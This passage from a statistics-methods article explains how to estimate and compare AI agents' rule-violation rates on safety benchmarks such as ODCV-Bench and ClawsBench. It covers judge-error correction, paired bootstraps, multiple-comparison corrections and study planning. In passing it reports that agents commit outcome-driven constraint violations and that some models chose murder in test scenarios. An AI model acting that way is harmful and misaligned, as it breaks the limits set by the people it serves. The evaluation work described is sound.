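If people have checked some of the judge's labels, the analyst can correct the rate. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity s is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and specificity c is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true violation rate is θ, the observed rate is

observed rate = s × θ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the violations that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

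θ = (observed rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language models that judge whether answers are correct. The formula works the same way for violations.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of runs. The corrected rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. In 1,000 runs, that means about 11 true violations. The judge would catch about 10 of them and falsely flag about 20 of the 989 clean runs. Two thirds of the reported violations would therefore be false alarms, even though the judge is right about 98% of clean runs.

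Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overestimates low violation rates and underestimates high ones. For this judge, false positives and missed violations cancel at a true rate of 16.7%. At a true rate of 25%, it would flag 24% of runs on average, so an analyst could also leave the data uncorrected and compare the interval for the observed rate with 24%.

The same calculation shows how much label error a verdict can tolerate before it changes. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's interval starts at 30.0%. If ODCV-Bench's panel caught every violation, the verdict "above 25%" would hold as long as specificity exceeded 0.93. If the panel missed a tenth of all violations, specificity would only need to exceed 0.90. Grok-4.20's verdict would hold with a specificity as low as 0.69. Without human labels, nobody knows the panel's specificity, but the calculation still shows which verdicts depend on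 it.

High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For an agent with a violation rate of 1%, a judge that never flags anything would be 99% accurate but would miss every violation.

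### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance. With the scenario-level standard error SE in place of their term for independent test items, the formula becomes

variance of θ = ( SE² + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s + c − 1)²

Here m₀ is the number of clean runs in the validation data and m₁ is the number of violations. The formula assumes that the validation runs are independent of each other and of the benchmark runs.

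Suppose the observed rate is again 3%, and the team estimated specificity from 100 clean runs and sensitivity from 50 violations. The uncertainty in specificity alone contributes a standard error of 1.6 points. Even with unlimited scenarios, the corrected rate would be 1.1% plus or minus 3.1 points, so the team couldn't claim a rate below 4%. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes, labelling more outputs with the judge reduces only the first term of such a variance, not the uncertainty from validation.

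Reducing that margin to one point would take about 950 clean validation runs. Sensitivity hardly matters here, because its term is multiplied by θ², which is tiny. The best division of human labels therefore depends on the rate. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of, for example, ten items of each type and using the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

The bootstrap can handle both sources of uncertainty without a formula. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, draws the test items and the validation items separately in each repetition. For a benchmark with scenarios, the procedure is:

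1. Draw scenarios with replacement, keep all their runs, and calculate the observed rate.
2. Draw with replacement from the clean validation runs and calculate specificity. Do the same with the validation runs that are violations to get sensitivity.
3. Apply the correction and store the result.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times and take the percentiles. Replace a negative limit with zero.

If the validation data contain several runs per scenario, step 2 should draw whole scenarios. If people checked some of the benchmark's own runs, the two parts are no longer independent. The analyst should then draw scenarios together with their judge labels and any human labels, and calculate all three quantities from the same draw.

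The judge's estimated sensitivity also depends on how the team selects runs for validation. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 1,000 runs, and people check all 30 but only 97 of the other 970. They have a one-in-ten chance of finding each violation the judge missed, so the raw counts overstate the judge's sensitivity. Giving each checked unflagged run a weight of ten corrects this.

A judge may make no errors on a small validation set. If it makes none on 50 clean runs, every bootstrap resample has a specificity of 1, so the bootstrap adds no uncertainty. But the exact upper limit for the false-alarm rate is 7.1%, so false alarms could explain all of an observed violation rate of 3%. The interval by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each type of validation data.

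### When the correction makes matters worse

The correction divides by s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. As J approaches 0, small errors in the validation data produce large errors in the corrected rate.

A judge's J can also differ between the models it assesses. Fiedler had the language model Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, with an interval that included zero. An analyst who validated the judge on the first model and reused the result for the second would apply the wrong correction. In Fiedler's simulations with a weak judge, applying the same correction to both models could make a comparison between them less accurate than applying none.

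When violations are rare, even small differences of this kind can change the corrected rate substantially, even with a strong judge. If the judge's specificity for a new agent is 0.97 rather than 0.98, the corrected rate in the earlier example is 0% instead of 1.1%.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that degrades more gradually when the judge is poor. It takes the violation rate among the human-labelled runs and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's rate on the test runs and its rate on the labelled runs. Lee and colleagues object that this method can be biased if the labelled runs differ from the test runs, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that those error rates can change from model to model. Labelling a random sample of the tested agent's own runs avoids both problems but requires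 new human labels for every agent.

Grader errors can be large. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured how often differently trained versions of a language model chose murder in test scenarios. A validation check showed that an earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had flagged about twice as many cases as it should have, and that the excess varied between versions. They replaced it with a grader based on Claude Sonnet, which they used for all their published murder rates.

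A twofold excess would turn a true rate of 15% into a reported 30%. With enough scenarios, the bootstrap would then give high confidence that the rate is above 25%. Dividing every rate by two would not have corrected this, because the excess differed between versions.

De la Fuente and Conmy also found that results could drift between evaluation batches. An apparent 8.3-percentage-point difference between two versions fell to 0.2 points when they measured both together. They now run a fresh baseline in every batch and combine batches only if the baselines agree. When testing a single agent against a fixed limit, the equivalent is to rerun a reference agent with a known violation rate and check the grader before deciding whether the agent passes.

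## Claims about several models at once

Many claims in benchmark papers involve several models, such as that one is safer than another, that most exceed a limit, or that new versions have improved. Separate intervals for each model can't settle such claims, because all the models ran on the same scenarios and so their errors are related.

### Drawing the scenarios once

Joint resampling is the scenario-level bootstrap described earlier, except that in each repetition the analyst uses the same draw of scenarios for every model. The analyst recomputes each model's violation rate on that draw, then uses the rates to calculate the quantity in the claim, such as the difference between two rates, the number of models at or above 25%, or a model's rank. The percentiles of that quantity over all repetitions give its interval.

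If a scenario that leads most models to commit violations appears three times in a draw, those models' rates rise together. Drawing scenarios separately for each model would lose this correlation. Li and colleagues use the same draws for every model in all their comparisons on ODCV-Bench. If a run crashed, they exclude it from that model's denominator only.

The method also works for an effect averaged over several models. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents either a plan for the task or shuffled policy text of the same length. They matched runs by model, task and repetition, and resampled whole tasks. The plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36, and the estimate stayed positive whichever model they left out. A 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 14.4 and just include zero.

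### Why a difference can be more precise than the rates

Suppose models A and B have the same number of runs in every scenario. The variance of the difference between their rates follows in three steps:

1. In each scenario, subtract B's average from A's. The difference between the two rates is the mean of these scenario differences.
2. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is positive if the scenarios that provoke A also tend to provoke B.
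3. Dividing by the number of scenarios gives the variance of the mean. With ρ as the correlation between the two models' scenario averages,

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)

If two models' violation rates have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times as large when ρ, the correlation between the two estimates, is 0, and the same size when ρ is 0.5.

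Checking whether two models' 95% intervals overlap is a poor test of whether their violation rates differ. Intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimated rates differ by 3.92 times the standard error of either one. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at 2.77 times that standard error if the estimates are independent, and at 1.96 times if their correlation is 0.5.

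Some ODCV-Bench scenarios provoke violations far more often than others. Across all 12 models, two scenarios produced violations in 83.3% of runs and four produced none. The published scenario rates and the models' separate standard errors together imply an average correlation of about 0.4 between models.

The same correlation makes averages over models less precise, so adding models to a benchmark doesn't make up for a shortage of scenarios. The 12 models committed 298 violations in 950 runs, a rate of 31.4%. If each model had run on its own set of 40 scenarios, the standard error of this average would be about 1.8 points. Because they shared one set, it is 4.1 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 23% to 40%.

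### Model contrasts on ODCV-Bench

The separate intervals for Grok-4.20 (48.7% to 76.2%) and Qwen3.6-27B (30.0% to 57.5%) overlap by almost nine points. But the two rates differ by 19.1 points, and Li and colleagues' paired interval for that difference (5.2 to 32.9 points) excludes zero.

Each separate interval is 27.5 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 7.0 points, and the paired interval implies a standard error of 7.1 points for the difference. With these values, the formula gives a correlation ρ of about 0.5.

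The next table compares the published paired intervals with intervals calculated as if the models were independent.

| Contrast | Difference | Paired interval | Interval if independent | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 minus Qwen3.6-27B | 19.1 | 5.2 to 32.9 | −0.4 to 38.5 | 0.5 |
| Grok-4.20 minus Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 19.1 | 3.7 to 34.9 | −0.4 to 38.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview minus GPT-5.5 | 22.5 | 6.2 to 38.8 | 4.3 to 40.7 | 0.2 |
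| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview minus Qwen3.6-27B | 0.0 | −16.2 to 16.2 | −19.4 to 19.4 | 0.3 |

Pairing changes the verdict for both Grok contrasts. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, whose separate intervals also overlap, even the independent calculation excludes zero.

Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B committed equally many violations, but either could have a true rate up to 16 points higher than the other's. To claim that two models are equivalent, a team has to choose in advance how large a difference it would tolerate and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. These data would support a claim of equivalence only if the margin were more than 16 points.

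Li and colleagues give no interval for the difference between Qwen3.6-27B and the larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, but their published counts are nearly enough to calculate one. Of 80 matched runs, 13 had a violation by only the smaller model, one had a violation by only the larger model, and 66 had the same outcome for both. The smaller model's violation rate is therefore 15 percentage points higher. The standard error is between 3.6 and 5.9 points, depending on how the 14 runs with different outcomes are spread over the scenarios. Even the larger standard error gives an interval of about 3 to 27 points, so the difference is clear although the two models' separate intervals overlap.

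The difference between the gpt-oss models is less certain and goes in the other direction. Only the 120b version committed a violation in ten matched runs, and only the 20b version did in four others. The larger model's violation rate is 7.5 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval for this difference includes zero under most of the ways these runs could be distributed across the scenarios.

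### Do most models reach 25%?

Nine of ODCV-Bench's 12 models have observed violation rates of at least 25%, so a majority reach that level in the observed data. To find out whether this would hold for new scenarios, an analyst could count the models at or above 25% in each joint repetition and report how often the count is seven or more.

The calculation needs each model's outcome in each scenario, but the tables published for ODCV-Bench (*Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*) give only scenario rates pooled over all models and overall counts for each model. The project website breaks results down by scenario and model, but only for the previous generation of models.

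The average count over all repetitions is about 8.2, below the observed nine, and depends only on the separate bootstrap distributions. The share of repetitions with a majority also depends on how the models' rates are correlated. A normal approximation gives a rough share of 96% if the models are independent, 87% if every pair has a correlation of 0.42, and 76% if all rates are perfectly correlated. The actual share could differ because some pairs of models are much more alike than others.

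The count is awkward to bootstrap because it changes by one whenever a model's rate crosses the 25% limit. GLM-5.1, whose observed rate is exactly 25%, is among the nine models counted but falls below the limit in just under half of all repetitions. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and gpt-oss-20b are three violations above the limit, and GPT-5.5 is three below. If a model's true rate were exactly 25%, more scenarios would not help, since its observed rate would still fall on either side of the limit about equally often.

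The share of bootstrap repetitions without a majority is not a p-value either. A p-value is the probability of results at least this extreme if the claim is false, whereas the bootstrap treats the observed rates as true. Suppose six models have true rates far above 25% and the other six have true rates of 24%. The claim that a majority exceed 25% is then false, but a study will observe a majority if just one of the lower six lands above 25% by chance. With standard errors of 6 points and a correlation of 0.42, that would happen in nearly nine studies out of ten, and many of those studies would also show a majority in most bootstrap repetitions.

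A stricter approach is to name the models that are above 25% and limit the chance that any of them is named wrongly. Holm's correction does this:

1. Test each model against the limit and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. With 12 models, compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. Only the models before it count as above the limit.

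The chance of making any false claim is then at most 5%, regardless of how the models are correlated, provided the separate p-values are valid. Grok-4.20 easily passes the corrected test. Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B, which are clearly above 25% when judged alone, become borderline. For Gemini, a one-sided t test on scenario averages gives a p-value of about 0.0065, or 0.07 after multiplying by 11. A test based on the Wilson formula with an effective sample size gives about 0.02 after the same correction.

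The stricter claim therefore covers one or three models, depending on the test. Showing that at least seven models exceed 25% would require the seventh-strongest result to be convincing too. That result is a rate of 28.8%, and its interval extends well below 25% even without correction.

### Contrasts chosen after the results

Li and colleagues state that they chose which models to compare after seeing the results and did not correct for all 66 possible pairs. Choosing a model for comparison because it ranked highest exaggerates differences, since its rank partly reflects luck. Suppose 12 models were equally safe, and each observed rate had a standard error of 6.5 points and a correlation of 0.42 with the others. The highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 16 points on average. A paired test of those two models that ignored how they were chosen would find a significant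 difference more than half the time.

Whether ODCV-Bench's differences in violation rate remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on how many comparisons the correction covers. Li and colleagues published intervals for five differences, the four in the table above and the one between Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.7. If the correction covers only those five, all four non-zero differences remain significant under Holm's method, though some only narrowly.

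None of the three non-zero differences in the table remains significant under Holm's correction if the family includes all 66 pairs. Their paired intervals imply p-values of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.017. Eight other pairs of models have rates less than four points apart, which is too close to be significant, so they come later in Holm's order. The correction therefore multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by at least nine, which gives at least 0.06.

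The larger family is more appropriate here because the ranking determined which pairs were interesting. A team that had named one comparison before running the benchmark would need no correction for it. Chandrahas likewise corrects for every pair that a ranking implies, including those nobody discusses. He reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, the three smallest of the eight gaps between neighbouring models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant.

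Chandrahas had only overall scores, so he used an unpaired test. He expects a paired test to distinguish at least as many models, since a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. His library also offers a paired permutation test, which suits small benchmarks if the analyst gives it scenario averages instead of individual runs. The test repeatedly reverses the sign of each scenario's difference at random, as if the two models were interchangeable. The share of repetitions in which the mean difference is at least as large as the observed one is a p-value, unlike the majority count.

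The test needs enough random reversals that a comparison can still pass after the correction. With 1,000 reversals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which becomes 0.066 when multiplied by 66, so the first comparison could not pass. With 10,000 reversals, the smallest corrected p-value is 0.0066.

The differences used to rank models on small agent benchmarks are often not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ClawsBench, Li and colleagues ran 45 pairwise tests across six models and three outcomes, and none was significant after Holm's correction. Although the observed rates of unsafe actions ranged from 7% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for three other models, the results don't establish which model is safest or show that the models are equally safe.

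Large effects can remain significant after the correction even with few tasks. The same study tested whether instructions for the office software, together with a general prompt, improved task success. On the common agent framework, the six models completed at most 8% of tasks without them and 39% to 63% with them. The improvement was significant in all 11 combinations of model and agent framework after correction for 33 tests.

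### Four rises and five falls

Li and colleagues also tested the predecessors of nine models on the same 40 scenarios with the same judges. They report in their abstract that the violation rate rose in four families and fell in five, and they describe this there as a count of point estimates. The paired intervals show how uncertain most of these changes are.

| Family | Change in violation rate (points) | 95% interval | Change in average severity (95% interval) |
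|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 4.1 to 4.20 | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 | +1.01 (0.59 to 1.45) |
| GPT, 5.1 to 5.5 | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 | +0.33 (−0.04 to 0.74) |
| Qwen small, 3-30B to 3.6-27B | +4.5 | −11.8 to 21.2 | −0.09 (−0.66 to 0.49) |
| Kimi K2, 0905 to 2.6 | +1.2 | −11.2 to 15.0 | −0.13 (−0.61 to 0.36) |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.7 | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.02) |
| GLM, 4.6 to 5.1 | −5.4 | −20.0 to 9.3 | −1.04 (−1.48 to −0.59) |
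| Minimax M, 2 to 2.7 | −6.6 | −15.0 to 1.8 | −0.32 (−0.58 to −0.07) |
| Qwen large, 3-Max to 3.6-Max | −6.7 | −22.3 to 9.6 | −0.31 (−0.88 to 0.28) |
| Gemini Pro, 3.0 to 3.1 | −11.8 | −26.0 to 2.3 | −0.52 (−0.97 to −0.08) |

The intervals exclude zero for two of the four rises and none of the five falls, so the direction of change is reasonably clear in two families. Kimi's rise of 1.2 points comes from one additional violation.

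Claude Opus's interval ends at exactly zero because the older version had one violation and the newer one had none, which means the violation rate cannot rise in any resample. A sign test on the one scenario where the two versions differ gives a p-value of 1.

A false alarm is also more likely with nine intervals than with one. Grok's rise is still significant by a wide margin after Holm's correction, but the GPT family's is borderline. Its adjusted p-value is just under 0.05 with a normal approximation and about 0.08 with a t distribution.

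By average severity, however, only Grok clearly became worse, while GLM, Minimax and Gemini clearly improved. GLM's newer version broke rules nearly as often as its predecessor by the benchmark's definition, but its average severity fell by more than one point on a scale of 0 to 5. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore find support for claiming either that newer models are safer or that they are more dangerous.

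The paper's broader conclusion, that safety does not reliably improve from one generation to the next, is better supported than the count of four and five. Grok's clear deterioration is enough by itself to show that improvement isn't guaranteed. The table doesn't show a general trend towards more violations, since the nine changes average only 1.3 points.

The count depends on using the same judges for both generations. An earlier version of the paper scored the older models with a single judge, GPT-5.1-Chat. Subtracting those rates from the current ones would show two rises and seven falls. Kimi's rise of 1.2 points, for example, would become a fall of more than 12. A bootstrap interval would not reveal this mistake, because resampling scenarios doesn't change the judge.

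### Intervals for ranks

A ranking can look precise even when the underlying rates are imprecise. The simplest way to compute an interval for each model's rank is to rank all models in each repetition of the joint bootstrap and take percentiles of each model's ranks. Like the majority count, ranks change in whole steps and are unstable when models have similar rates. The intervals can also be too narrow at the top and bottom of the ranking, where the model with the highest observed rate can only move down.

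Pairwise comparisons give a safer interval for a model's rank. The analyst counts how many other models have clearly higher violation rates and how many have clearly lower ones, after correcting for all pairs. The remaining models could rank on either side. With 66 pairs, the simplest correction requires a difference of 3.37 standard errors instead of 1.96.

If we apply this method to ODCV-Bench's separate intervals and treat the models as independent, six models have clearly lower violation rates than Grok-4.20, so Grok's rate could rank anywhere from highest to sixth-highest. Only Claude-Opus-4.7 has a clearly lower rate than Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, and no model has a clearly higher one, so Gemini could rank anywhere from first to eleventh. These ranges are wider than necessary because they ignore the positive correlation between models. Joint resampling of the scenario-level results would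 narrow them, but it would not determine the order of Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B, which have identical observed rates.

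## Planning: more scenarios or more runs

A team planning a benchmark has to divide its budget between writing scenarios and running them. The team can use the variance formula, (B + W/m)/G, to find the best division once it knows roughly how similar runs of the same scenario are and how much a new scenario costs.

### What another run adds

Li and colleagues measured this similarity in a pilot for ClawsBench, the benchmark for office agents. They ran one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 30 times on each of 40 tasks and found an intraclass correlation r of 0.48. At that value, five runs of one task provide as much information as about 1.7 independent runs, ten provide as much as about 1.9, and no number of runs provides more than 2.1 would. For a claim about new tasks, the pilot's 1,200 runs provided about as much information as a single run on each of 80 tasks.

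The correlation also depends on which outcome the team measures. Li and colleagues split each task's runs into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed across tasks. Their results imply an r of about 0.35 for unsafe actions, 0.47 for safe completions and 0.58 for task success. Five runs of a task are then worth 2.1 independent runs for unsafe actions but only 1.5 for task success.

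Li and colleagues used the agreement between halves to justify five runs per task in the main experiment, citing a reliability of at least 0.84 for all three outcomes. That figure applies to ten runs per task, and the reliability for unsafe actions with five runs is about 0.73. Reliability here measures how well the runs distinguish risky tasks from harmless ones. If the team only wants the overall rate, high reliability is a reason to stop adding runs, because further runs of the same task will mostly end the same way.

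### The best number of runs per scenario

Suppose that writing and testing a scenario costs as much as c runs. The best number of runs per scenario follows in three steps:

1. G scenarios with m runs each cost G(c + m), so a budget of K pays for K/(c + m) scenarios.
2. Putting this number into the variance formula gives (B + W/m)(c + m)/K.
3. Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m, Bm and Wc/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal.

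The result is

best m = √( c × W/B ) = √( c(1 − r)/r )

The best number of runs per scenario does not depend on the budget K. A team with twice the budget should therefore write twice as many scenarios and run each one as often as before. The table gives the best number of runs, rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of one.

| r | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 86 |
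| 0.35 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| 0.48 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 33 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The exact number matters less than the table suggests. Say a run costs $5, a scenario costs $500 and the team has $22,000. With a violation rate of 25% and an r of 0.48, it could buy any of these designs:

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 6.6 points |
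| 5 | 41 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 40 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 36 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 29 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 22 | 6.4 points |

Running each scenario five to 20 times is nearly as good as the optimum of ten, but 100 runs per scenario would be almost as wasteful as one.

Most benchmarks test several agents on the same scenarios, which spreads the cost of writing them. With k agents, each agent's share of that cost is c/k, which replaces c in the formula. ClawsBench has 33 combinations of model, agent framework and instructions. If writing one of its tasks cost as much as 100 runs (an assumed figure), each combination's share would be about three runs, and two runs per task would be best, instead of the five that Li and colleagues used. For the same money, five runs per task give a standard error about 12% larger than two.

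When the formula gives a value near one, a single run per scenario is enough to calculate an interval from scenario averages. A second run is still useful because B and W can't be separated without it.

### Scenarios needed for a threshold claim

The power of a study is its chance of reaching a verdict that is in fact correct. Suppose a team wants to show that an agent's violation rate is above a limit, using a one-sided 5% test, and wants an 80% chance of succeeding. The lower bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the observed rate. For that bound to clear the limit in 80% of studies, the true rate has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The gap Δ between the true rate and the limit must therefore be about 2.49 standard errors. Since the standard error is the standard deviation S of the scenario averages divided by √G,

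scenarios needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × S²/Δ²

For Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview on ODCV-Bench, S is 0.456. With that spread, detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 128 scenarios, more than three times as many as ODCV-Bench has. Detecting a gap of 20 points takes about 32, because doubling the gap divides the required number of scenarios by four. Using the t distribution adds one or two scenarios to each figure.

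The next table shows that extra runs help little. It uses Gemini's estimated B of 0.164 and W of 0.088 and treats the two wordings of a scenario as repeated runs.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios for a 10-point gap | Scenarios for a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 39 |
| 2 | 128 | 32 |
| 5 | 112 | 28 |
| 20 | 104 | 26 |
| Unlimited | 101 | 25 |

For the 10-point gap, going from two runs to 20 raises the total from 256 runs to 2,080 and saves 24 scenarios.

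A team can also start from the number of scenarios and calculate the gap it can detect. With 40 scenarios and two runs each, it has roughly a 40% chance of detecting a 10-point gap and an 86% chance of detecting a 20-point gap. The chance reaches 80% at a gap of about 18 points. With ODCV-Bench, a team can therefore reliably confirm that an agent exceeds a 25% limit only if the agent's true rate is at least about 43%.

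The spread S depends on both the rate and r, and is largest when the rate is near 50%. If the agent's true rate were 35%, with the same r as Gemini's, the 10-point gap would take 116 scenarios. If the team expects the agent to commit no violations, the numbers of clean scenarios given earlier apply instead. If the scenarios come in families, G is the number of families.

### When repeated runs pay

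Repeated runs help most when the claim covers only the scenarios in the benchmark. With Gemini's B and W, going from two runs to 20 on each of 40 scenarios lowers the standard error for those scenarios from 3.3 points to 1.0. The standard error for new scenarios falls only from 7.2 points to 6.5. A team that reruns the same suite after every update should therefore spend its money on more runs.

Repeated runs of each scenario are also necessary for claims about consistency. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 10% of its runs of every scenario, and another breaks it in every run of 10% of scenarios and never in the others. Both have a violation rate of 10%, and one run per scenario could not distinguish them. But if a user gives the agent the same task ten times, the first agent has a 65% chance of at least one violation, while the second has a 10% chance on average.

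Milletarì and Kundu analyse the matching measures for success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For violations, the chance of at least one in k attempts can be estimated from v violations in m runs of a scenario as

1 − C(m − v, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The team needs at least k runs per scenario. With two violations in 20 runs, the estimated chance of a violation in five attempts is 45%. Simply raising the observed share of clean runs to the fifth power gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overstates consistent success on average, so in a safety test it understates the risk.

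They compared a language model before and after further training on 507 business tasks. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the field, but the chance of at least one success was not clearly different in five attempts and almost the same in 20. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

Scenarios with a violation probability near 50% should also get more runs. The variance of a single run is 0.25 when the violation probability p is 50%, but only 0.05 at 95% and zero at 100%. For a claim about fixed scenarios, the most efficient plan gives each scenario runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so a 50% scenario should get 2.3 times as many as a 95% one. In ClawsBench's best single condition, which used Claude Opus 4.6, the agent never passed 16 of the 44 tasks and passed six in fewer than 60% of runs.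 Further runs of the 16 would probably have changed little.

However, a few clean runs don't prove that a scenario is harmless, so every scenario needs a minimum number of runs. The final rate should weight all scenarios equally so that the close ones don't dominate it.

### How precise is a pilot?

A pilot with at least two runs of each scenario gives an estimate of r. For normally distributed outcomes, the standard error of this estimate is approximately

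(1 − r)(1 + (m − 1)r) × √( 2/(m(m − 1)(G − 1)) )

This is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels. It gives ClawsBench's 0.48 a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.60, even though the pilot had 1,200 runs. Five runs on each of 240 tasks would have halved the standard error with the same number of runs.

Smaller pilots are much less precise. With ten scenarios and five runs each, an estimate of 0.48 has an interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.79. The estimate of 0.65 for Gemini on ODCV-Bench depends mainly on the seven scenarios where the two runs disagreed, and resampling the 40 scenarios gives a range of about 0.4 to 0.85.

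This matters little when choosing the number of runs. If a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per scenario falls from 22 to five as r rises from 0.17 to 0.79. In the $22,000 example, using either number would have raised the standard error by less than 4%.

The number of scenarios is more sensitive because it is proportional to S², which is hard to estimate well from ten scenarios. A cautious team can instead assume the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 for a quantity between 0 and 1. Then 155 scenarios are enough for a 10-point gap and 39 for a 20-point gap, whatever r turns out to be.

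A pilot on one agent, such as the one in ClawsBench, may also be a poor guide to other agents, because r differs widely between models on ODCV-Bench.

### When more tasks don't help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that adding tasks will not always fix an agent leaderboard. Their main result concerns a different claim from the advice to add scenarios, although their argument seems to contradict that advice.

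Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on tasks such as web browsing, programming and customer service. Each run combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. For each of the nine benchmarks, they used a Bayesian model to separate the variation due to tasks, models, scaffolds and their combinations. They then used these components to calculate reliability, the share of the variance in relative standing that reflects lasting differences, which is 1 for a perfectly repeatable ranking.

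Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves, whatever scaffold they use. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The reason is visible in the error variance of a model ranking, written here in words:

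model–scaffold variance/scaffolds + model–task variance/tasks + remaining variance/(tasks × scaffolds)

Adding tasks shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. The first term comes from some models doing better with some scaffolds than with others, and only testing more scaffolds reduces it. When the model and scaffold are fixed, the first term is no longer an error, and Hardy and colleagues' formula divides every other term by the number of tasks. This agrees with (B + W/m)/G, which describes one agent with a fixed scaffold.

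A model's violation rate can also depend on the framework it runs on. On ClawsBench, with full instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 23% of safety runs on one framework and 33% on another. With skill files but no general prompt, the rates were 18% and 48%. Adding tasks would make each estimate more precise, but it would not produce a single rate for the model. For the three other models that Li and colleagues compared on two frameworks with full instructions, the rates differed by at most three percentage points.

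Several conditions limit the result. The nine benchmarks already had between 33 and 307 tasks, so they already had much of the possible gain from adding tasks. Each had only two or three scaffolds, so the scaffold estimates are imprecise. On Online-Mind2Web, agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of models was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). Reliability is also lower when the models are closely matched, even if each score is precise. Hardy and colleagues calculated reliability on the log-odds scale, so the figures are only approximate for ordinary percentages.

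A threshold claim needs more than a reliable ranking. If a benchmark contained unusually tempting scenarios, all agents might break more rules and keep the same order, but more of them would exceed a 25% violation rate. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. For a fixed agent, the error from an unusually hard or easy set of tasks also shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so adding scenarios still helps.

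They also found that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. This assumes that the benchmarks already exist and are similarly informative. A safety team that wants to make a general claim should likewise prefer scenarios from new domains to more scenarios from a domain it already covers.

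### Stopping early

Instead of fixing the number of runs in advance, a team can keep going until the result is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a package called optstop that automates this:

1. Run a batch of test items in random order.
2. Update a hierarchical Bayesian model and calculate 97% credible intervals for each item and for each combination of model and task.
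3. Stop sampling an item or a whole combination once its interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points, or has almost stopped shrinking.
4. If the estimated rate is below 1%, multiply the width by five before comparing it, so that rare events have more time to appear.

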